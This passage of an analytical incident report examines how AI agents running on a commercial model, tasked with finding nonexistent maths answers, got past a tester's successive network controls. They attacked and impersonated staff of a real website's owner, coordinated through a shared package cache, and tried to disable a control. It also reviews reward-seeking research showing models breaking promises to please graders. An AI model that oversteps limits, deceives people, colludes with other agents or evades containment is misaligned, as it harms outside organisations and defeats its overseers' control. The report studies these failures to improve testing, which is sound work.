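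It is unclear how the agents could tell that a site was a copy. Copies usually differ from the original in small ways. For example, a search box may return nothing because its database is missing. A secure website also normally presents a certificate issued by an outside authority, which a copy lacks unless the tester arranges a substitute. An agent combing a site for hidden answers has a good chance of noticing such differences.

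In one respect this was worse than Irregular's tests in May. According to Google, Gemini mistook real companies for part of an exercise in those tests and stopped when it learned they were real. In October the agents correctly identified the imitation and then looked for the original.

The agents may have had an innocent reason for bypassing the redirect. Their task was to find official answers, which an imitation site wouldn't be expected to hold, and neither IT之家 nor Punto Informatico mentions anyone telling them that the live site was now off limits. From inside the environment, a site name that leads to the wrong machine can look like a fault. Even so, the redirect failed, because it was supposed to keep the agents off the live site whatever they believed about the redirect.

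### The block on the site's network address

Trajectory Labs next blocked only the address that the agents had used, which left the rest of the internet reachable.

The block was not enough because the site had more than one address, as most large sites do. Operators usually make a site available at several addresses so that visitors can still reach it when one machine fails or is busy. Many also hire a delivery company that keeps copies of their pages on computers around the world, and the addresses can change without visitors noticing. One address may also serve many unrelated sites, so blocking whole ranges of addresses can cut off things that the agents legitimately need. Blocking only the addresses that agents have already used avoids this problem, but the agents can then reach the site through an address that hasn't been blocked yet.

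The agents switched to another address and reached the real site again. This took little ingenuity, since they had already discovered that a direct connection worked.

The block indicates that Trajectory Labs was by then checking where its agents connected. But the lab learned about each route by seeing the agents use it, so Epoch AI's servers had already received the traffic by the time the researchers acted.

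The press accounts describe three occasions when the agents contacted the live site directly: the first attempts, the return after the redirect and the return by a second address. Epoch AI also counts three events in October, though it may have divided them differently. If both counts cover the same events, direct contact had ended by Saturday 31 October, and the agents accessed no private data on either return. They may have done little more than read pages. IT之家 says they reconnected and regained access to pages, and doesn't mention new attacks on the database.

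### The proxy rule

Trajectory Labs then changed its network proxy to forbid direct connections to Epoch AI's website. This was a better control than the address block because a proxy usually receives the requested site's name as well as its IP address, so a single rule can cover every address the site has. Neither press account describes direct contact with the live site after this change.

The rule could work only if the site's content was unavailable anywhere else. One agent found a third-party web reader, a service that fetches a page and passes on its text, and used it to get the content. The proxy treated this as a connection to the web reader, which no rule prohibited. In the office example, the employee's friend rings the pizzeria and reads back the menu.

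Punto Informatico reports that the pages the agent got were public, which makes this result milder than the previous two. The agent's own environment never connected to Epoch AI, and this kind of reader generally can't log in to a site or write to its staff. Trajectory Labs had also let the agents use these same pages at the start of the experiment.

It was still a failure of containment, because the agent got material from a site that its operator had just cut off. Such a relay can also carry information outwards, even when it is only meant for reading. It also hides where a request came from, because the website logs the visit as coming from the reader, and may not log it at all if the reader already has a copy of the page. Epoch AI would have had trouble noticing this episode, and more trouble connecting it with Trajectory Labs.

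Google's filters had little chance of catching it either, since the request is suspicious only to someone who knows about the proxy rule.

Both press accounts attribute the discovery to a single agent. The route may have been hard to find, or the round may have ended before other agents found it.

### Separation between the agents

Testers who run many agents at once normally give each one its own sandbox so that one agent's discoveries don't reach the others. This also lets them count each agent as a separate result when estimating how often the model misbehaves.

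Agents with a command line often need to install packages of ready-made software. A package cache keeps a copy of each downloaded package so that later requests for it are faster. A tester who connects otherwise separate agents to the same cache assumes they will use it only to get software.

Trajectory Labs' agents used the cache as a message board to share ways of evading the restrictions and exploiting flaws. IT之家 reports that the researchers discovered this through technical analysis, so they evidently hadn't set up the board themselves. They might have anticipated it, since OpenAI's agents had used a shared package repository in much the same way before the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues had described that message board in August. Agents can communicate through any store that one can write to and another can read, even if its owner meant it for something else.

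One agent posted a way past the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of Epoch AI's site. Another agent followed the advice, obtained credentials and used them to open pages. Testers build such copies to see whether agents will exploit flaws they come across. The break-in took place on this copy, inside the test, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that no private data was lost.

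The second agent only had to read a message to learn about the flaw. It might not have been able to find the flaw itself, or might have needed many more hours to do so. The first agent had nothing obvious to gain from posting the message. In July, some of OpenAI's agents went further to help one another, risking failure on their own tasks to gather information for the group.

Some of Trajectory Labs' agents also tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. It is unclear whether they met it on the copy or on the live site, and whether any succeeded. The attempt is hard to excuse as a misunderstanding, because a CAPTCHA is meant to keep automated visitors out, whereas a failed connection might be a technical fault.

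Neither press account gives the date of the first message on the board, so it is unclear whether several agents found the site's second address independently or copied it from one another.

### The environment without internet access

For the final round, Trajectory Labs moved the agents to a fully isolated environment with no internet access. This was meant to prevent all outside contact, including by routes nobody had thought of.

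Argon runs on Google's computers, so an agent built on it can't be entirely offline. The usual solution is to run the loop, which exchanges text with Google, outside the sealed environment and the tools inside it. The model can still issue commands, but they run on machines that can't reach the internet.

This kind of setup is safe only if nothing except the text crosses the boundary. The tester has to turn off any tools that run on Google's side, such as web search. The machines inside also cannot share a service, such as a package cache, with machines that are online.

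The agents tried to switch off the environment's simulated network control, a stand-in for the device that would normally restrict their access. IT之家 doesn't say whether they succeeded. Either way, the attempt didn't affect anyone outside, because there was no internet connection behind the control. Neither press account describes contact with an outside system in this round.

This attempt is in some ways the most worrying evidence about the model in the series. In earlier rounds the agents had gone around a control and left it in place, but this time they tried to remove one. On a real network, removing a control could expose every other program that relies on it, and would weaken the operator's ability to stop the agents later.

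A more charitable interpretation is that an agent might have mistaken the control for a broken component, since an engineer whose connection fails may well look at the firewall, the device or program that filters network traffic. How plausible this is depends on how the researchers had labelled the control and what the agents wrote in their reasoning before they acted, but the press accounts don't include either detail.

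The isolation appears to have held, but this was not a hard test of it, because agents busy with a switch connected to nothing have less reason to look for weaknesses in the real boundary.

### Why one block after another fails

While the agents were online, Trajectory Labs responded in much the same way each time, by finding how they had reached the site and closing that route. This kind of block removes one way to reach a goal, but the agents still have the goal. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes dozens of AI breaches in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. In the OpenAI case, Axios reports, the agents found another way to communicate within two days and then coordinated more aggressively.

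An impossible task makes this worse, because agents that reached the real site through one address and found no answers there had as much reason as before to look for another address.

The tester also discovers a route only when an agent uses it. This would be a reasonable way to find gaps in a closed laboratory, but on the open internet it means that an agent makes at least one unwanted contact with somebody else's system before each new entry is added to the blocklist.

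The number of agents also matters. As an invented example, suppose that an environment has one gap and that 80 agents, working independently, each have a 1% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%, so there is a 55% chance that at least one finds it. With 40 agents, that chance is 33%.

To keep the risk that at least one of 80 agents beats a control down to 5%, the tester would need to limit each agent's chance of beating it to about 1 in 1,560. A control that looks very good when the tester tries it on one agent can therefore work poorly on a large batch.

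Sharing discoveries raises the average number of agents that get through. If 80 agents each have a 1% chance and can't communicate, an average of 0.8 will succeed. If they all read the same message board, one agent's discovery lets all 80 through, and the average rises to about 44.

Suppose there are five such gaps and the tester closes them one at a time. The table gives the chance of another escape at each stage, again assuming the agents search independently.

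| Gaps still open | Chance that a single agent finds at least one | Chance that at least one of 80 agents does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.9% | 98% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 96% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 91% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 55% |

Closing the first of five gaps removes about a fifth of the risk with a single agent but almost none with 80, because 80 agents will probably find one of the other four. A tester who has closed a gap after each of four incidents is still more likely than not to have a fifth incident.

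The 1% is made up, and real agents running on the same model aren't independent. They tend to have the same ideas, so 80 of them will search fewer places than 80 different people would. If they all thought exactly alike, 80 agents would be no more likely to find the gap than one, although if one found it, they all would.

Communication has the opposite effect, because agents that can read about one another's failures don't need to repeat them. If they divided up the search with no overlap, the 55% could rise to as much as 80%.

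The chance of finding the gap also grows with time. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding it per hour, instead of per run, 80 independent agents have a 91% chance of finding it within three hours. The prompt had told the agents never to stop, so they had good reason to keep going.

Failed attempts do little to discourage the agents. A human intruder risks being caught each time and may give up out of fear or boredom. For an agent, an attempt that uses 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs three cents at Argon's introductory price, which the tester pays.

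Fixing gaps one at a time has some merit, and software companies constantly repair flaws this way with tolerable results. Trajectory Labs' controls also became broader over time, and the outcomes became milder, from direct contact with the live site to one agent reading public pages through an intermediary. If there were only a small, fixed number of gaps, the researchers would eventually have closed them all.

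But a software company is usually repairing its own product, whereas Trajectory Labs was trying to list the routes to a website across the whole internet. Other people keep adding routes, and any new service that fetches pages for its users may be one. Allowlists and full isolation avoid this problem because they don't require a complete list of what to block.

### The suspension of testing

Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on Monday 2 November after seeing a series of unauthorised actions, including the attempts to switch off controls in isolated environments, according to GeekWeek's *Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Badacze musieli zatrzymać testy*.

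The suspension came after the round that posed the least danger to anyone outside. Each time the agents had returned to Epoch AI's live site, which Trajectory Labs had agreed to stop testing against, the company had added another control and let the testing continue. Perhaps it regarded each return as a technical gap that the next control would fix. That view was harder to hold after the offline round, when the agents had no way out and tried to remove the restriction anyway. However, GeekWeek doesn't explain the timing, and the company may have just needed a few days to go through its logs to see how much had happened.

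The table below gives the furthest point the agents are known to have reached under each control. The message board may have been in use during several rounds.

| Control | Meant to stop | Assumed | What the agents did | Furthest point reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local copy with a DNS redirect | Visits to the live site by name | Agents would look up the name and accept the copy | Recognised the copy and connected to the real address | Epoch AI's live site |
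| Block on a network address | Connections to that address | The site had no other usable address | Switched to another address | Epoch AI's live site |
| Proxy rule | All direct connections to the site | The site's content could come only from the site | One agent used a third-party reader | Public content, through an intermediary |
| Separation between agents | Sharing of discoveries | Agents would use the package cache only for software | Exchanged methods through the cache | Credentials and pages on the deliberately vulnerable copy |
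| No internet access, with a simulated network control inside | All outside contact | No other connection crossed the boundary | Tried to switch off the simulated control | Nothing outside |

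## November 2026: what the parties disclosed

The test became public within two weeks of its suspension. Epoch AI had published its incident report online by 14 November. Trajectory Labs had published a report and a blog post by 17 November, when news sites began to summarise them. It is unclear which organisation published first.

The disclosure was quick by the standards of 2026. The first public disclosure about Irregular's May tests came on 30 July, more than two months later. In October the target had noticed the agents itself and was free to publish, so Trajectory Labs had little chance of keeping the matter quiet even if it had wanted to.

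The press coverage is wide but draws on few sources. On 17 November, IT之家 summarised Trajectory Labs' report and blog post, and Punto Informatico published its version of BleepingComputer's article. Poland's Geekweek followed on 18 November, as did the Portuguese magazine PCGuia with *Gemini 4 Argon tenta invadir site real durante testes de segurança* (Tróia, 2026). Agreement among these outlets adds little confidence, because none of them appears to have had its own evidence. It matters more whether Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs agree, and whether each was in a position to know.

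### What each party could observe

Epoch AI had its server records and the hotline messages. A web server can log the time, page and source network address of each request. These records can show that someone tried an SQL injection, and Epoch AI's staff could see that a message falsely carried a colleague's name. But they could not see the prompt, the agents' reasoning or anything that happened on Trajectory Labs' local copy.

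Trajectory Labs wrote the prompt, chose the model and could read the agents' transcripts, including the commands they ran and the results. It could not tell from the transcripts whether Epoch AI meant the pages that agents reached to be private.

Agents can also falsify transcripts, as some of OpenAI's did in July. Nothing suggests that Trajectory Labs' agents did this, but matching their transcripts against Epoch AI's logs would be a good check on the first round, because the agents never got into Epoch AI's server and so could not have altered its logs. None of the press accounts mentions anyone making this comparison.

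Google could see the text that passed through its API, and it knows which model answered and how often its filters blocked requests. As long as it keeps logs of this, it could confirm several claims for which Trajectory Labs is the only public source.

The table shows who could check the main claims and whose account supports them. Trajectory Labs' account here comes from press reports.

| Claim | Who could check it | Whose account supports it |
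| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents probed the live site and impersonated staff | Epoch AI, Trajectory Labs | Both |
| The agents accessed no private data | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon | Trajectory Labs, Google | Trajectory Labs |
| Nobody told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone | Trajectory Labs, Google | Trajectory Labs |
| 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours | Epoch AI, Trajectory Labs | Trajectory Labs |
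| Agents returned to the live site twice | Epoch AI, Trajectory Labs | Trajectory Labs; Epoch AI's count of three October events fits |
| Agents used a web reader and a message board, and tried to switch off a simulated control | Trajectory Labs, and Google in part | Trajectory Labs |

Two organisations with different interests both say that agents probed a real site and posed as real people, so the main claims are well supported. Trajectory Labs is the only source for most of what happened after the move to the local copy.

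That account still deserves weight, because much of it embarrasses the company that published it. But the claim about the prompt helps Trajectory Labs, and a reader would need the full prompt to judge it.

The model's identity also rests on a single source, since Epoch AI had not verified it. Outside investigators often have trouble identifying models too. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents active on the public internet, includes a volunteer's post of 14 October about apparent agents searching five archives of historical newspapers, with the note "Model and operator unknown." Another post from the same day does name models, but it concerns public benchmark runs, in which the models were presumably identified.

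In this case the doubt is small, because Google could easily contradict Trajectory Labs if it had named the wrong model.

### Errors in the coverage

The least reliable item is DoNews' *Gemini 4 Argon智能体被曝绕过安全限制攻击真实网站* (2026), a short news flash labelled as AI-generated. It dates the test to November, though the agents first attacked the site in late October. It describes all 487 messages as disguised, but IT之家 says only some of them impersonated staff or came from supposed engineers. It also places the attempts to get past a CAPTCHA in the same three hours as the messages, although IT之家 mentions them only later, along with the message board.

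The agents had internet access by design in the early rounds and got around rules about where they could connect, so Geekweek's claim that they escaped from the test environment is misleading. For the one round where the environment was sealed, IT之家 reports only an attempt to switch off a simulated control.

PCGuia's headline calls them Google's agents. Google made the model, but Trajectory Labs ran the agents and was responsible for containing them.

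IT之家's headline says 40 agents attacked a real website. Its article says that about 40 began probing the site, but not how many went on to attempt an injection or impersonate someone. AISI's July report set a better example by giving the number of out-of-scope actions, the number of runs they came from and the total number of runs. The press accounts of the October test contain no such breakdown.

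### The faults Trajectory Labs admitted

Trajectory Labs admitted two procedural faults, according to IT之家. It had run the experiment without the consent of the organisation its agents attacked, and it had relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards without adding its own protections.

The second fault is that the test relied for safety on the same safeguards it was testing. It was meant to find out whether agents would overstep their limits with Google's safeguards switched on, but nothing else protected Epoch AI, an outside organization. If the safeguards failed, the researchers would get an interesting result while Epoch AI's website came under attack.

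Argon was on general sale and the assignment was about mathematics, so a researcher might reasonably have thought it needed less protection than a hacking exercise with the filters off. Thousands of customers were presumably giving the same model access to the web with no special precautions, but they were mostly not giving it impossible tasks and telling it never to stop.

Trajectory Labs wrote in its blog post that tests of capable agents can easily affect real systems and people, and that the industry has no common safety standards for them. The lack of standards partly excuses the missing protections, but it is a weaker excuse for the missing consent, because security testers have long asked a system's owner for permission before testing it.

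IT之家 presents the two faults as examples, so Trajectory Labs may have admitted others. The press accounts don't mention the company admitting that it was slow to stop the agents on the first day, or that it should have ended the test when they first returned to the live site. Both failures seem to me at least as serious as relying on Google's filters. By the time the agents first returned, the company knew what they would do.

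Epoch AI's position had also changed by then, because it had agreed to further testing on the condition that the agents stay off its live site. Nobody had asked Epoch AI before the agents first used the site. When they came back, Trajectory Labs had an agreement with Epoch AI but could not keep to it.

### Why consent matters when nothing is taken

Trajectory Labs had reason to foresee an attack. Its researchers were testing whether agents would break rules under pressure, and they gave the agents a task that pointed to a site known to hold private answers. Trajectory Labs could still argue that it had only asked its agents to read a public website, which anyone may do without permission and which developers have agents do every day without contacting the site's owner. But that argument would be stronger if an attack had been harder to foresee.

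Trajectory Labs could have asked Epoch AI for permission first with little effect on the experiment. In a penetration test, a company hires people to attack its own systems, and the two sides agree in writing on what the testers may touch and when, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Most of the company's staff may not know about the test, so their reactions are still realistic. Epoch AI could have consented in the same way without the agents knowing. If it had refused, Trajectory Labs could have started with the local copy.

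If Epoch AI had known about the test beforehand, it might have moved unpublished problems off any connected system for a few days, or arranged a way to have the agents stopped at once. Instead, its staff found unknown agents looking for administrators' credentials and, as far as the press accounts show, heard from Trajectory Labs only the next morning. Until then, they had to assume that the attack might be real.

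Consent also leaves the decision to whoever would bear the loss. If FrontierMath's secret problems had leaked, nobody could have undone it. The agents got nothing, but that depended on defences Trajectory Labs had no way to check beforehand. The employees whose names the agents used were also at risk, since a convincing fake message could have embarrassed them or misled their colleagues.

Harmless intrusions can also be illegal. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for instance, unauthorised access can be a crime even if the intruder takes nothing. But the offence requires intent, and it is far from clear how that applies to a tester whose agent attacks a site it was only meant to read.

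None of the press accounts gives the hours or money Epoch AI spent on the episode. Its staff noticed the activity, set up the hotline, dealt with Trajectory Labs, and had to establish that no private data was gone before saying so in an incident report. Reading all 487 messages would take one person about four hours at half a minute each. Some of this work was voluntary, because Epoch AI chose to open the hotline, but it would have had an intrusion to investigate in any case.

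### Google's response

Punto Informatico reports that Google knows about the test, but that it is not known whether the company has improved its protections. The article doesn't say who informed Google or when. Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the test by early December 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that in September Google answered press questions about the May break-ins by calling them a case of "mistaken identity".

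A reply would be useful because Google made claims about Argon's monitoring when it announced the model. *谷歌推出Gemini 4 Argon，重返AI前沿但访问权限受限*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Google said the monitoring could catch the model doing more than its user intended and stop it. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, said Google had seen these protections work.

An agent that searches for a stranger's administrator credentials to look up mathematics answers is fairly clearly exceeding what the user asked for. The monitoring may not have covered outside customers' agents, or may have covered them and missed this. It may also have blocked many attempts that nobody has reported. Google could tell from its logs which of these happened.

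Google may have responded without saying so. Companies often change filters without announcing it, partly to avoid helping people get around them. But the agents ran through several rounds over several days until Trajectory Labs suspended testing, so Google apparently did not cut off the account while they were active.

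## Was it the model or the test?

Bot Mutiny reports that Google did not count the May break-ins as misalignment because, by Google's account, Gemini stopped each time it found itself inside a real company's website. The October agents did badly by that standard, since some of them recognised an imitation site and went looking for the real one. But their task was impossible and their prompt told them never to stop, which left them few acceptable options.

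Customers who write sensible instructions have little to worry about if the prompt and the task produced the behaviour. But if Argon behaves this way whenever it gets stuck, many of them will eventually see it, because ordinary tasks often turn out to be impossible.

Researchers had the same argument about the summer's incidents. Scientific American's August article on AISI's July test, *AI agents went rogue again*, quotes people on both sides.

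### What the agents were asked to do

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, put the responsibility on people. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told the magazine. She sees the incidents as a new case of an old problem in machine learning, in which a system finds a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but violates its designers' intent. She thinks calling this an AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made it possible. She worries more about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm.

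AISI partly agreed about its own test, and asked readers to interpret the incident cautiously because its design choices had influenced the result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly warns that many of the most alarming findings in misalignment research come from experiments in which researchers give a model a goal and then deliberately add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight.

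Several facts about the October test support Mitchell's view. An agent that took the prompt literally could not end its run by reporting failure. Each new control closed a route to the website but left the assignment unchanged, and apparently nobody told the agents that the live site was now out of bounds. The researchers also built some of the temptations, including the deliberately vulnerable copy and the simulated network control. A model has to infer what its user cares about from the prompt, and a prompt that repeats "NEVER" in capitals suggests a user who cares a great deal about the answers and little about anything else.

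But her remark about hacking does not apply to this test. AISI had asked its agents to attack a simulated network, and they attacked other things as well, whereas Trajectory Labs asked its agents to look up answers. Defending Argon the same way would mean arguing that a model told not to give up can be expected to hack, which would not reassure anyone who wants to use it.

Encouraging a model to persist is also quite normal. Axios describes how Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematics problem after 650 failed ideas, while the person overseeing it mostly offered encouragement such as "keep going". Claude still had plenty of legitimate mathematics to try, whereas the October agents, after reading some public pages, had hardly anything honest left to do except ask Epoch AI. So the insistent prompt may cause trouble only when combined with an impossible task.

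### What the agents chose to do

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, instead stressed that over the summer agents had repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He suspected that this behaviour was hard to remove, because similar behaviour had appeared in models from several developers, all of which had enormous financial reasons to get rid of it. He told Scientific American that the science was too immature to settle whether it was inevitable.

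The October test fits his argument better than the July test did. In July, AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters and set a hacking exercise, and an agent might reasonably lose track of where the exercise ended. In October, Argon's agents were given a research task with the API safeguards on, so they had no such boundary to misjudge and had to introduce the hacking themselves.

The prompt explains why the agents kept going, but not why they chose the methods they did. If a sales manager tells his staff never to take no for an answer and one of them forges a customer's signature, the manager deserves some of the blame, but most people would still think there was something wrong with the employee. The agents could have kept going indefinitely by sending honest questions to the hotline, but some of them posed as members of Epoch AI's staff.

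Similar things have happened without Trajectory Labs' prompt. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw that let it reserve places months further ahead than the system normally allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used another flaw to cancel a stranger's reservation. This was an ordinary request outside any test, although booking a full class resembles an impossible task.

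Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report a closer parallel in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. They found that apparent AI agents looking for public data had tried a basic SQL injection on the US Department of Education's civil rights database and made a crude attempt to hack Library and Archives Canada. Both attempts failed. A volunteer's post published by Transluce describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get past a US government website's bot checks during benchmark runs, with no confirmed success.

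These cases make it unlikely that the October behaviour came only from one badly written prompt. They don't rule out a large effect from the prompt, because Cable and colleagues worked from traces that agents had left on public web services, and those traces don't include the operators' instructions. The cases also suggest that the problem isn't specific to Argon.

### Whether to call it misalignment

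As this report has used the term so far, behaviour can be misaligned whatever caused it. Impersonating a real employee to get confidential material is misaligned if neither the developer nor a reasonable user would accept it, even if a prompt pushed the model into it. The person who wrote the prompt may also be at fault.

The agents' actions differ considerably on this point. The impersonation and the attempted injections are clear cases. The return to the live site and the attempt to switch off the simulated control are less clear, because the agents may have mistaken either obstacle for a fault. Reading public pages through an intermediary is milder than either.

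People also use the word for a lasting tendency of the model, and most of the disagreement is about that. Mitchell was mainly concerned with who had created the conditions for an incident, and Hobbhahn with what such models will do next. Both can be right about October, because Trajectory Labs could have run a careless test of a model that does have a bad tendency.

### Reward-seeking as a possible cause

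One explanation for such a tendency is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader is usually a program. If it checks only the final result, an undetected trick scores as well as honest work, while a truthful report that the task can't be done may score nothing.

A model could learn a habit of trying anything that might work. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and aiming for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

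Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world where the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

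The documents described only what each party wanted, not how an AI model behaved, so that the model could not just imitate an example. They had to cover both parties because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to assume the others shared it. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve a strange claim there or recognise it as a test.

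They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in most cases. They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Early experiments used trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

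The experiment most similar to the October test concerned honesty. Its documents described tasks blocked by a constraint and specified whether the grader rewards an agent for secretly violating the constraint or for admitting failure. The researchers then gave the model a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish only by breaking that promise.

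| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. It became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

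This could apply to Argon. An agent that thought its assignment was a graded exercise might expect the grader to have an answer key and to give no credit for reporting failure. It would treat the network controls as obstacles unless it thought the grader was checking whether it respected them, and it might take "NEVER give up" as a hint about what earns the reward.

But nobody has shown that this happened. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run of another company's model, and Højmark and colleagues note that they mostly used short, simple programming tasks. The version of Argon that Google sells has had safety training, which the o3 snapshots lacked. No published study has applied the method to Argon. The method requires retraining copies of the model, so someone who can only send Argon prompts cannot use it.

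The agents' conduct doesn't settle the question either. An agent would also hunt for the answers if it were persistent by habit and gave no thought to a grader, or if it tried too literally to please the user. OpenAI's agents left clearer signs of their motive in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that those agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. The October agents looked for evaluation logs, which is ambiguous because a log may contain both the right answer and details of how a program marked responses.

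Trajectory Labs could look for evidence by searching its transcripts for reasoning about graders, but finding none would prove little. In a set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final actions at it in 39 to 42%.

### How much models differ

Models misbehaved at different rates in AISI's July test, which suggests that the test alone didn't determine the behaviour. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The true gap may be smaller, because some Mythos 5 agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them, but the other five models had no recorded cases.

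However, a model's record in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's pre-release tests of Sol, in which METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests.

Training makes a large difference too. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the automatic tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models. On one matter of coding style, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, up from 33 before the training, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, up from 2.

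This is evidence that the model is part of the explanation. Low rates may still be misleading, because a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't. In one example selected by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

None of these figures gives a rate for Argon. AISI ran its test about two months before Google announced the model, and the other results concern models from other developers. Even a rate for an earlier version of Argon could mislead, since the two o3 snapshots from the same training run had gaps of 16 and 78 points. The tasks also differ. Cheating can be as mild as editing a file the model should have left alone, and a model that does that readily might never write to a stranger under a false name.

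The October results also don't show how often an individual agent misbehaves, because they describe what happened across a batch of agents. If 40 independent agents each had an 8% chance of misbehaving, there would be a 96% chance that at least one did. If each had a 0.8% chance, there would still be about a 27% chance. A report that some agents impersonated staff, or that one found a web reader, is therefore compatible with models that misbehave at very different rates. The probing is more informative because about 40 agents took part, but it was also the least serious behavior.

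### The missing comparisons

The press accounts describe one model, one insistent prompt and one kind of impossible task. To find out how much each contributed, a tester would have to change them one at a time.

The easiest change is a neutral prompt that sets the same ten nonexistent problems, drops the "NEVER" instructions and perhaps adds that "I couldn't find them" is an acceptable reply. If the impersonation disappeared, the insistent wording would be largely to blame, and Google could reasonably advise customers not to write such prompts. If the agents still posed as staff, Argon would be much harder to defend.

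A tester could also keep the insistent prompt and ask for answers that exist on public pages. The answers should be fairly hard to find, because an agent that finds them at once has no reason to try anything else. Scientific American notes that some of AISI's agents overstepped their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. If Argon's agents went after administrators' passwords when the answer was in a public document they hadn't yet opened, their behavior could no longer be excused on the grounds that the task was impossible, as it was in October.

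Testers could also check whether the agents simply didn't know the limits, by telling them in the prompt to use only public pages and not to pose as anyone else. If the agents then complied, Argon's weakness would be in inferring rules that most people take for granted, and customers could partly fix that by writing the rules down. If they didn't comply, their behaviour would closely resemble the late o3 snapshot's broken promises. But an explicit prohibition might make the model suspect a test, so good behaviour should be interpreted cautiously.

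Finally, the tester should give other models the same prompts, tools and copy of the website. If they all behaved like Argon, the cause would be the setting or something common in how developers train agents. If most of them reported failure and stopped, the cause would be something about Argon. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be useful choices because comparing their behavior here with AISI's results for them would show whether overstepping in a hacking exercise predicts anything about an errand like this one.

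These changes would be best tested in combination, since the prompt may matter only when the task is impossible. Two prompts, two kinds of problem, and a prohibition either present or absent make eight conditions, so 40 agents in each would mean 320 runs per model. The agents would need to be separated, with no shared package cache, or one agent's idea could spread through a whole condition and look like 40 independent results.

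Forty agents would be enough to detect a large effect, such as a fall from 50% to 20%, but not to show that a model is safe. If none of the 40 misbehaved, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 runs with no violations.

Trajectory Labs has the transcripts from October, so it could count how many of its agents attempted an injection, how many impersonated someone and how many did neither. This count would be useful and would require no new runs.

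## What safer testing requires

After the October test, Trajectory Labs advised testers to run misalignment tests in fully isolated sandboxes, even when the model is already on sale to the public and the task has nothing to do with security. Both conditions held in its own test and had made it look fairly safe.

A misalignment test is riskier than ordinary use because the tester chooses the task, the prompt and the number of agents to bring out behaviour that the developer has tried to train away. If the test works, some agents may take unauthorised actions, so it makes sense to decide beforehand where they can act.

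Trajectory Labs also said it was drafting safety standards for this kind of work, but it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Irregular had promised a white paper after its own incident. On 12 October, AISI published its view of which technical practices frontier AI organisations most urgently needed and how it would develop them with industry. For now, testers have to work out most of a test design from the incidents themselves.

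### Seven measures set against October

The table lists seven measures, with an October failure that each would have addressed and one that it would have left.

| Measure | Would have addressed | Would have left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outside connection by default | The attacks on the live site and both returns to it | The attempt to switch off the simulated control, which happened offline |
| An allowlist where the task needs one | The switch to a second address, and the web reader | The first attacks, if Epoch AI's site was on the list |
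| No writable resource shared between agents | The message board in the package cache | The impersonation of staff, which an agent could do alone |
| Controls out of the agents' reach | The attempt to switch off a control, had it been a real one | The web reader, which got round the proxy rule without altering it |
| Live monitoring | The search for administrators' credentials on the first day | The first probe of the live site, if the monitor only raises alerts |
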